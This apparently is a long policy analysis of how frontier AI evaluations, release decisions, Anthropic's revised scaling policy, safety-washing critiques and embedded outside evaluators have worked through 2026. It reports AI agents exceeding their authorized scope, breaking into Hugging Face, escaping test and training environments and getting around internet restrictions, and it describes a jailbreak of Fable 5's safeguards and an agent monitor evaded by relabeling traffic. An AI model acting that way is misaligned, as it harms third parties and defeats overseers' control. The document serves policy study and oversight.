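The wider buffer makes companies act on models that are far from dangerous. Suppose again that danger begins at 40-hour tasks. To allow for a ten-month delay and a one-doubling shortfall, the trigger has to be 3.5 doublings lower, at about three and a half hours. METR's January figures put GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, so the rule would already have applied to it. A company could reasonably accept that if the rule required only a cheap filter, but a requirement to stop work would be much harder to defend.

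Testing more often mainly requires staff and access. A METR time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and could in theory take a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment fails and people have to check whether the model cheated. Two weeks is an eighth of a four-month doubling time, so for tests of this kind the testing isn't the main source of delay. But METR can't test everything, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. Laboratory trials with human participants are far slower, and a developer couldn't repeat one every month.

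Some evaluators want outsiders to test models during training, which would catch a capability before the company uses the model internally. CSIS recommends recurring evaluations and a fresh assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially, which would also cover later checkpoints. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing that independent evaluators work inside companies continuously, with access comparable to that of employees. The evaluators would examine how a company monitors and restricts its own AI agents, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

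Two early trials suggest that embedding outside evaluators in AI companies is useful but still far from continuous oversight. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face breach, staff from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days, but they could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

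Earlier tests can't make up for unlimited acceleration. If capability doubled every two months, the arrangement with all three changes would give four months of warning after a one-doubling shortfall, which is no longer than the delay. The developer could still gain time by stopping work on more capable models as soon as a test came back positive. The buffer would then have to cover only the gap between tests and the time the testing takes, at least for its own models.

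## Whether test results have changed release decisions

An early warning helps only if someone acts on it. The response premise is the claim that someone does. Companies have now tested frontier models for long enough that their past release decisions offer some evidence on whether this claim is true.

A test result can change a release to different degrees. A company may add safeguards and still release the model on schedule. It may restrict access by offering the model only to chosen customers or switching off some of its abilities. It may delay the release or cancel it. Each option usually costs more than the one before, so a company that readily adds safeguards hasn't shown that it would cancel a release.

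A test result changed a release decision only if the company would have decided otherwise without it. Companies have reasons to credit their tests for decisions they made on other grounds, such as a shortage of computing power or pressure from a government. Outsiders can rarely settle this, but they can look for evidence in how the same company treated a model that scored lower on the same test. It also matters whether a rule required the response. A company that responds to a test at its own discretion hasn't shown that an if-then commitment would bind it when it would rather not act.

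### Findings by outside evaluators

In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues published a systematic count of responses in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

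The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate company response to each of the 179 findings. They counted a mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the findings, or 86 percent. They also documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

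Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the serious findings they acted on, because a company can fix a problem without saying so, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator who prompted it. The 154 findings with no public response, 86 percent of the 179, were therefore not necessarily ignored. If companies had quietly acted on 42 percent of those 154, they would have responded to half of the total.

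Relying on published reports could also bias the count in either direction. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before they decide on a release. If evaluators leave out problems that the developer has already fixed, published reports will overstate the share of problems that go unfixed. But the count would miss any adverse findings that developers keep from the public. Charnock and colleagues point out that some evaluators' contracts contain exit clauses, which let a developer withhold such findings and disclose only that a review took place.

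The Belfer researchers also covered only third-party findings, and companies do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and classified 68 percent as internal. A company might act promptly on its own results but neglect those from third parties.

The count is stronger evidence about companies' accountability than about their behavior. In most cases the public can't confirm that a company responded to a serious finding, so it can't rely on the response premise even where the premise is true. As one remedy, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes requiring companies to document what they did about each finding and why, and to submit this to the evaluator and to the authority that oversees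 evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the system to check that the correction works where people use it and hasn't caused related faults.

### The main cases

Individual decisions show more about why developers made them than the count does. The table lists the best-known cases from 2025 and 2026 and, for each, the most plausible explanation other than a capability test result.

| Date | Test or event | Action | Rival explanation |
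|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's biology tests could not rule out danger | Added safeguards | Anthropic had already built them and could afford them |
| July 2025 | OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" in biology | Added safeguards | OpenAI already expected its models to reach this level |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview exploited unknown software flaws | Restricted access | Limited computing capacity, or publicity |
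| June 2026 | Amazon researchers bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards | Government order, 19-day suspension, new safeguard | Anthropic's wider dispute with the government |
| June–July 2026 | OpenAI's tests put GPT-5.6 Sol below "Critical" in cyber | Restricted preview and delay | The government wanted time to test, whatever the result |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cyber | Restricted features | The Hugging Face breach in July |
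| August–September 2026 | Agents broke out of test and training environments | Training pauses | No capability threshold involved |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorized scope in tests | Cancelled the planned October release | Recent incidents and political attention |

The two biology cases are similar. Anthropic's models had come close to a threshold in its policy, and the company activated its "ASL-3" protections without knowing whether the models had passed it. These protections include filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that o3 was "on the cusp" of its "High" threshold. That July, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a browser and other tools, as having reached the threshold, and described this as a precaution. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*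 (2025) records that OpenAI also treated GPT-5, its next flagship model, as "High" in biology and chemistry.

In both cases, a written policy probably contributed to the company's response. Anthropic says it developed its filters to comply with its own standard, and lists this among the policy's successes. A company without a threshold would have had less reason to build filters before it needed them. But both companies released their models, and the safeguards they added placed little burden on them, so these cases support the response premise only for responses of that kind.

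### Claude Mythos Preview

The best evidence that capability test results can lead a developer to restrict a release comes from April 2026. In testing, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it decided "based on these findings" to give the model only to a small number of partners, who would use it for cyber defense. According to Fortune (2026), the partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and roughly 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

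A comparison with the company's previous model supports this account. In one test, the model started from a browser crash and had to gain control of the user's machine. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Mythos Preview succeeded 72.4 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.9 percent. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 to everyone. A shortage of computing power or a wish for the publicity that exclusivity brings could also explain a limited release, but not why Anthropic chose so many partners who maintain software that other people depend on. The case refutes any claim that no evaluation has ever constrained a release.

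But the restriction was looser than it sounds. The LessWrong critic guesses that between 2,000 and 20,000 people had access, and points out that Anthropic did not use its usual filters to block their requests.

Anthropic also said, in a footnote, that its decision did *not* stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The critic takes this as a sign that the policy no longer constrains anything, and argues that its latest version "is specifically designed to not block new releases". A reader replied that the policy may have worked, since Anthropic applied it, judged the catastrophic risks low, and limited the release because of a more specific threat. The reader's interpretation fits this case better, because no version of the policy had a formal threshold for hacking skill. The earlier version listed it only as a capability under "active assessment", so it probably wouldn't have blocked Mythos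 Preview on those grounds either.

This is still awkward for evaluation-based governance, because the clearest case of a capability test leading a company to restrict a release involved no if-then commitment. Anthropic's managers saw a result that alarmed them and used their judgment. They had also done so earlier, when signs during training led them to delay wide internal use of the model for a 24-hour alignment review, which the company had never done before. Other managers, or the same ones under more commercial pressure, could have decided differently without breaking any promise about hacking.

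### Two government interventions

A test of safeguards, not of dangerous capabilities, led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms because of how powerful it was. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave it only to a small number of trusted partners.

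Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off for all customers. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later confirmed that the order followed a report of such a bypass. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

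Before the launch, government testers, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behavior. The Amazon researchers hadn't found one either. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it lists, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so others can check the claim.

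Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also interrupts more harmless coding work. Government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change, and access returned on July 1. The Belfer researchers found few documented cases like this, in which an outside finding led to a response and a retest. The response was also binding and fast. But nobody had agreed in advance how serious a bypass had to be before a government should act, and the order may have been out of proportion to the danger. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability.

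OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows that a release can wait for testing even when no test has had a bad result. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit that model to vetted partners. OpenAI's own tests had put Sol, its strongest version, below the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. The Telegraph India's *Sol searching* describes trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers in which Sol found bugs and the building blocks of an exploit but didn't assemble a complete working attack on its own.

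OpenAI agreed on June 26 to start with a limited preview of GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government choosing the customers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, reported that the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release by July 8, ending a preview limited to about 20 partners. The government's wish to examine the model caused this delay. The case doesn't show what officials would have done if they had found something alarming, since the executive order behind the arrangement was voluntary.

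### GPT-6 Astra and the pauses

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which Sol had not. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at that level, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it called Astra its first "Critical" model. It began releasing Astra two days later but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

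OpenAI's treatment of Sol and Astra suggests that the threshold mattered, but the evidence is weaker than for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, between the two releases, and after that OpenAI would probably have restricted a stronger model whatever its test scores. OpenAI also still released the model that received its framework's highest rating for hacking, though the rating determined which features customers received.

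The only known cancellation of a release was based on propensity evaluations rather than capability evaluations. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Capability thresholds were designed to avoid relying on this kind of evidence.

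The training pauses followed incidents rather than test results. In August, OpenAI announced that after the Hugging Face breach it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic halted its external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models with tools after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

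Across these cases, capability tests had less influence on decisions that were more expensive for companies. They led companies to add filters and restrict features, but propensity tests led to the cancellation, and accidents led to the pauses. There are few cases, and the public hears only about those that companies or reporters disclose. A company might have abandoned a model early because of a capability test without telling anyone.

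A defender of if-then commitments can also reply that the condition for a pause has never been met, so no promise to pause has been broken. Anthropic still judged the catastrophic risks low when it released Mythos Preview to its partners. On this view, companies have done roughly what their policies required at the levels their models have reached, and the harder promises have not yet been tested. That is a fair reading of the record up to 2026, but Anthropic, which had published the first of these promises, withdrew it before it could be tested.

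### Anthropic's new policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary, but a footnote allowed exceptions. The policy's first version limited these to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then try to persuade the US government to regulate.

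Version 3.0 changed the policy's main commitments as follows:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable | No such commitment |
| Protection against theft by state-backed hackers | Anthropic's own commitment at a higher capability level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | At least the same protections, whatever competitors do |
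| Models that automate AI research | A case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Work toward published safety goals, once a model can compress two years of progress into one |
| Competitors with better safeguards | No general commitment to match them | A significant effort to match them, if costs are comparable |

The company did not lower any of its existing protections. It kept an officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. Besides its Risk Reports, it added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. It grades itself against these goals. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve a Risk Report if the company justifies going ahead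 partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk other developers already create.

In explaining the change, Anthropic said the policy had pushed its staff to build stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But it had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. Its test results were too ambiguous for that, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. The policy's higher levels also required defenses that one company might not be able to build. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. It said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

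Williams and Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive as they studied it. They describe three choices Anthropic faced. It could keep the promise and pause, which in its view would let less careful developers take the lead. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer more information in return, the option they prefer. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

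That last point softens their verdict on the new policy but counts against the old one. If informed observers didn't expect Anthropic to keep its most important if-then commitment, the response premise was already weak for expensive responses before version 3.0 made this visible. Williams and Freund also blame Anthropic for letting people believe the commitment was firmer than it was. They think the company could have bound itself in cheaper ways, such as guaranteeing a minimum level of staff or money for its safety goals, or requiring the board to approve any model above a certain capability. They also think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, because it argues that the problem is one of collective action.

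Other companies show some signs of the weakening that critics feared. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, an NPR segment from July 2026, cites a third-party review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. This doesn't show that they were following Anthropic's example.

The reporting duties that replaced the promise have already caused a dispute. Under the new policy, Anthropic must publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. It published one for Mythos Preview on April 7, the day it announced the model. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, another LessWrong post, argues that this was late because some partners had received access well before then. That depends on whether early access for partners counts as a public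 deployment. No harm followed, but the dispute shows that even a duty to publish leaves much room for interpretation.

The threshold for automating AI research is the more serious test of the new policy. Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview did not cross it, but was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. The LessWrong critic of that release objects that the threshold is an acceleration in capabilities of about 2 times, and that in one measurement Anthropic found an acceleration of between 1.86 and 4.3 times, depending on when the faster trend is taken to have started. Anthropic had already argued in the system card that the faster progress came from causes other than AI doing research.

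Its argument depends on how much faster research goes when researchers become more productive. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. If progress increases with productivity raised to some power *e*, called the elasticity, then

acceleration = 4^*e*

and the result is below 2 only if *e* is below 0.5. The critic cites two published estimates, one between 0.2 and 0.5 and the other between 0.4 and 0.7. Across that whole range, the acceleration could be anything from 1.3 to 2.6 times. Anthropic may well have been right about Mythos Preview, but the evidence did not settle the question, and the company answered it in its own favor.

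By November, METR thought that Anthropic's newer models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, if a model passed the lower of its two research thresholds, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Under version 3.0, if a model passes the remaining threshold, Anthropic must pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap, and must bring in an outside reviewer if it has significantly redacted its Risk Report, but it does not have to delay a release.

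## Safety-washing: tests as permission to keep scaling

Safety-washing is using safety work, here testing, to win trust or permission that the work doesn't justify. Some critics think testing wins AI companies trust easily, much as an apparent promise to pause did for Anthropic. For more than two years, many people trusted Anthropic partly because they thought it had made that promise, and it dropped the promise without ever having to keep it.

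Safety-washing differs from measurement theater in that a company can do it with a good test. Suppose a company finds that its new model can't complete a simulated network attack, and would have held the model back if the attack had succeeded. That isn't theater, because a different result would have changed the decision. But if the company then tells a legislature that its testing shows AI developers can regulate themselves, it is safety-washing, because no hacking test can support that claim. As with theater, the company may be sincere. To detect safety-washing, outsiders have to ask what people granted the company because of the test, and whether the result justified it.

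Ren and colleagues (2024) used the same word for a different problem, which is that some benchmarks researchers present as measures of safety mostly track a model's general capability. A developer can then report gains in capability as progress on safety. Better benchmarks could fix this, because the fault is in what the benchmark measures, but they wouldn't stop a company from claiming too much based on a sound result.

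### The burden-of-proof argument

An adviser to the campaign group ControlAI made the broadest version of the charge in an essay from around the start of 2026, *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*. The adviser thinks organizations such as METR, Apollo Research and AISI do more harm than good, even though many of their staff want to prevent human extinction.

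Apollo had published the assumptions behind its work, and the first two were that regulations require independent audits and that they require action after worrying results. The ControlAI adviser replied that no such regulations exist. If no law stops a company from deploying a dangerous model, the company can deploy it even after a test finds the danger.

In 2023, leading AI researchers warned that the technology could cause human extinction, though they disagreed about how likely this was and when it might happen. The adviser thinks such a warning, in a field where experts can't agree on the basic facts, is reason enough to put the burden of proof on a company and stop it until it proves that its research won't kill everyone. Evaluators instead let the company continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. Yet they admit that they can't show a model to be safe, and AISI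 says in its account of its methods that it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe".

Finally, the adviser argues that evaluators aren't independent. Companies decide whether and when evaluators get access, and under what confidentiality terms. Staff also move between developers and evaluators. METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and AISI's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The adviser objects to the pattern, not to any one person. Evaluators who share a social circle and a job market with developers will tend to worry about the same things, and may hurt their careers by criticizing a company. Politicians who don't know this may take evaluators' silence about extinction as a neutral expert's judgment that the matter isn't urgent.

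### Replies to the argument

Commenters on the essay pointed out that some regulation does exist, listing the EU's AI Act and laws in California, New York, Texas and South Korea. One noted that the EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators. Another said, without giving an example, that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting such laws passed. Several argued that a legislature can more easily require inspections if competent inspectors already exist, because it only has to make a voluntary practice compulsory.

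These replies refute the adviser's claim as stated, but not a narrower version of it. Apollo's first assumption, that laws require outside audits, is becoming true. Its second, that laws require action after a bad result, is true only in a weak sense, because even under the EU's code companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The adviser also believed that no outside evaluation had ever led to a model being held back before release. The 2026 restrictions don't clearly contradict this. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview because of its own tests, and the US government suspended Claude Fable 5 after its release.

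On the burden of proof, one commenter answered that in common-law countries the public already has to persuade legislators before anyone can restrict a new product. Evaluators didn't create that default, but they may make it look more respectable, because a company that releases a model after weeks of testing appears to have met a standard even if the law set none.

How many models regulators can stop depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose evaluators test 100 models and find 5 clearly dangerous, 55 clearly safe, and 40 unclear. If the public has to prove danger, regulators can stop only the 5 dangerous models. If developers have to prove safety, regulators can also stop the 40 unclear ones. As models outgrow the tests and more results become unclear, decisions depend less on the tests and more on who bears the burden of proof.

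When Anthropic and OpenAI added biology safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out danger, they in effect accepted the burden of proof for a fairly cheap measure. Neither has accepted it for stopping development. The adviser's charge is therefore much stronger against using tests to justify continued scaling than against using them to decide on filters.

The commenters disagreed most about independence. One compared evaluators with financial regulators, who also hire from the industry they supervise because few other people understand it, and said that critics should judge evaluators by what they do rather than whom they know. The adviser answered that companies hide information, so outsiders must rely on weaker evidence such as personal ties. Both points are reasonable. A shared career history is a reason to check an evaluator's work more carefully, but it isn't evidence that a particular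 result is wrong. The control of access is a more serious problem because it affects even evaluators with no personal ties to the industry.

Another commenter thought that even accurate reassurance can mislead. If an evaluator tells a politician that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe, the politician may stop paying attention just before a later model can. The commenter concluded that it might be better for evaluators to select facts that lead people to take the danger seriously. But people would then have no reason to believe an evaluator who did find danger. Evaluators could avoid both problems by stating how long they expect a reassuring result to hold.

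### Alarming results as publicity

A company can also benefit from a test that makes its model look dangerous. Leicht's essay *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time OpenAI released o1, argues that findings about scheming or hacking imply impressive abilities, which suits a company that tells investors it is close to human-level AI. Developers can encourage such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in their reports. Journalists add to the effect, since a model that misbehaves in 1 percent of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in half.

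Leicht supports testing but worries that it will be discredited if companies release models alongside alarming results and nothing bad happens, because people will learn to ignore the results. Either the model really was dangerous, in which case evaluators should have called loudly for the company to stop, or the result only showed where the technology was heading, in which case the alarm was overblown. Leicht wants evaluators to specify whether each result concerns the current model or a trend, and wants each evaluation to lead to a recommendation, from "don't release this" to "release without limits". A separate body could make the recommendation, because evaluators may not want to make political judgments. Outsiders could later check who had raised a false alarm.

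The ControlAI adviser complains that evaluators reassure people, and Leicht complains that their findings advertise the product. Both effects depend on the company being free to decide how to respond to a result. If a high score on a hacking test automatically delayed a release by six months, few companies would want a high score for the publicity.

### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling

People who worried about AI disagreed about responsible scaling policies (RSPs) from the start. In October 2023, a few weeks after METR published its template, *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) defended the policies against campaigners who wanted an immediate pause. Evan Hubinger disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy.

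He set out a path in which companies would first voluntarily promise to stop scaling when their models reached certain capabilities, and governments would later turn those promises into law. Early on, tests could show that models were too weak to take over from humans, and companies would openly admit in their policies that nobody yet knew how to show that a stronger model was safe. By the time models were strong enough to be a threat, researchers would ideally have tests based on an understanding of a model's internal workings, and a company whose model couldn't pass them would have to stop scaling.

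Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause must have a condition in mind for ending it, and should try to get that condition written into the policies. He thought companies would give up hypothetical future profits more readily than present ones, and that early wins would make later ones easier. Campaigners who wanted a permanent stop could also use the policies by demanding thresholds that no company could meet.

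The first reply to his post accused the policies' supporters of defending an ideal version while companies published vague ones. The commenter argued that a good policy would name its tests, the scores that trigger a response and the safeguards that follow, but that for the most dangerous models, existing policies amounted to a promise to work something out later. The commenter also objected to supporters calling a moratorium unrealistic, because influential people who say this help make it true.

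Simeon Campos, who was working on AI standards in Europe, compared the policies with risk management in older industries. A nuclear regulator begins by stating how much risk it will accept, such as core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. Anthropic's policy instead listed capabilities and called some dangers "unlikely", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. It also had no systematic process for finding unforeseen dangers. Campos criticized the exception that METR's template allowed for a company with reckless rivals, because every company considers its rivals reckless. He also objected to the name "responsible scaling", because it implies that scaling will continue. He suggested calling the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and stating that governments shouldn't base policy on them.

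Campos informally asked forecasters and researchers he knew about the risk of extinction from a model at Anthropic's third safety level. He reported that they put it at more than 1 percent a year, and in some cases at up to 5 percent. Anthropic has applied that level's protections since May 2025 without a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence against the estimates, since even a 5 percent yearly risk leaves a 95 percent chance of no extinction in a given year.

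Supporters of the policies replied that Campos had missed the main disagreement. They agreed that the current versions were inadequate, but thought passing weak rules now would make stronger ones easier to pass later. Campos expected governments to have too little time to try again.

Karnofsky took a position in between. He thought the world wasn't ready for powerful AI and that regulation would have to be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. Like METR, he saw the policies as a way to win wide support for a pause that depended on test results. Critics answered that weak policies would make things worse if people mistook them for adequate ones.

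### What the participants said in 2026

The same people returned to the subject in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. Hubinger said people should now give less weight to the hopes he had described, because they depended on the policies becoming law, which he now thought extremely unlikely. Karnofsky said some of the project's founding hopes looked untenable. He thought the campaign for an immediate pause had fared even worse, since he had seen almost no political interest in limiting the size of training runs. One critic, who had wanted governments to slow AI down directly, replied that public support was about where he had expected it to be in 2023. Another participant conceded that this critic's view of the policies had held up better than their own, but still rejected some of his wider conclusions.

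They also disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. The critic said its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky said a voluntary pause was never a core goal of the project and that he had seen few specific examples of people relying on such a promise. If the critic's account is right, the policy won more trust than its text justified, since the text included exceptions and allowed for revision. That would be safety-washing even if every employee believed what they said.

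The critics were right that a voluntary promise to pause would not last. Their claim that the policies would lead nowhere is less clearly correct, since the EU and three American states now require or encourage companies to write similar frameworks. One commenter told Karnofsky that the EU's code already contains the kind of strict rule he thought no government had come close to adopting. But the code also lets signatories define acceptable risk themselves, which is the weakness Campos identified. Nobody can know whether campaigning for direct limits would have achieved more.

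In 2023, a commenter on Hubinger's post proposed that companies publish two sets of rules, one they would follow alone and a stricter one they would follow if others agreed to it. Anthropic's 2026 policy does this by separating its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, so readers can see how far apart the two are.

### Who controls an outside evaluation

A company's claim to have passed an outside test is worth less if the company controlled the test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and colleagues, describes two common arrangements in which the company sets the terms. In one, it invites evaluators in and may limit what they report. In the other, it commissions and pays them.

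The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to choose evaluators that no AI company owns or governs and that do no other significant business with AI companies. It says evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose how much access they had, and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. These conditions still let a developer pay for its own evaluation, so an evaluator that hopes for a second contract may soften its report even though its current payment doesn't depend on the findings.

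The letter responded to promises from several chief executives in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the terms.

| Assessor | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | "Agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" | Narrower than METR's own proposal from October |
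| Apollo Research | Four months working within OpenAI | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Transluce | Models, safety documents and researchers | Only those that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI and Goodfire have not defined the term |

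In many cases, OpenAI can also approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, concludes that this isn't independence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is more positive. He calls the four organizations credible and welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

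Some of these limits have ordinary reasons, such as protecting a model's weights. OpenAI's choice of interviewees is harder to defend. Charnock and colleagues, who argue for embedded evaluators, say that interviews let evaluators compare a company's official account with what its staff have seen. Evaluators lose much of that check if the company picks who is interviewed. A separate concern is that Goodfire could end up judging models it helped to train, because its tasks include fixing unwanted behavior and improving alignment.

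### Whether embedding evaluators would help

Evaluators inside a company can find faults that outsiders could not. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that the system for monitoring AI agents covered only traffic it recognized as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing one setting relabeled an agent's traffic, so the monitors ignored it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the sequence of events supports it.

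Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection in its title. In the investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, for example, the three researchers had more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

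Even people with complete access can miss what they are looking for. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model whose severe misalignment did not show up in the company's own automated tests, even though the model was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An embedded evaluator running the same tests would have missed it too. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to many interacting agents, because each step adds sources of variation.

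Apollo Research concedes much of this in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), warning that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to disprove specific safety claims made by the developer. This would make safety-washing harder. If a company claims that its monitors cover all its agents, one unmonitored agent refutes the claim, and METR found something close to this at Anthropic. A claim that a model has no hidden goals is much harder to refute, so a failed attempt to refute it should give less reason to trust the company.

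The terms Charnock and colleagues recommend would also give evaluators more power than OpenAI's agreements appear to. A company would have to give a reason whenever it refused a request for information. It could remove sensitive details from a report but not unfavorable findings, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the missing details affected the conclusions. Serious problems would go to the company's board and later, if other checks failed, to the government. The proposal's weakness is that a company can decline, and so avoid the embarrassment and lawsuits that its rivals risk by admitting evaluators.

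### Independent verification organizations

Some legislators want the state to decide who counts as independent. An independent verification organization is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. California passed the first general framework for these organizations in September 2026. The organizations must show a state agency their expertise, independence and methods, but developers don't have to use them. Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five organizations. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would go further by requiring large developers to undergo an assessment every six months.

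Licensing could exclude evaluators with obvious conflicts of interest, but it doesn't determine who pays them. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the payer from the evaluator without charging taxpayers. A levy on AI companies could do this if a public body, rather than the company under review, assigned the evaluator. That body could also guarantee evaluators access and enough time.

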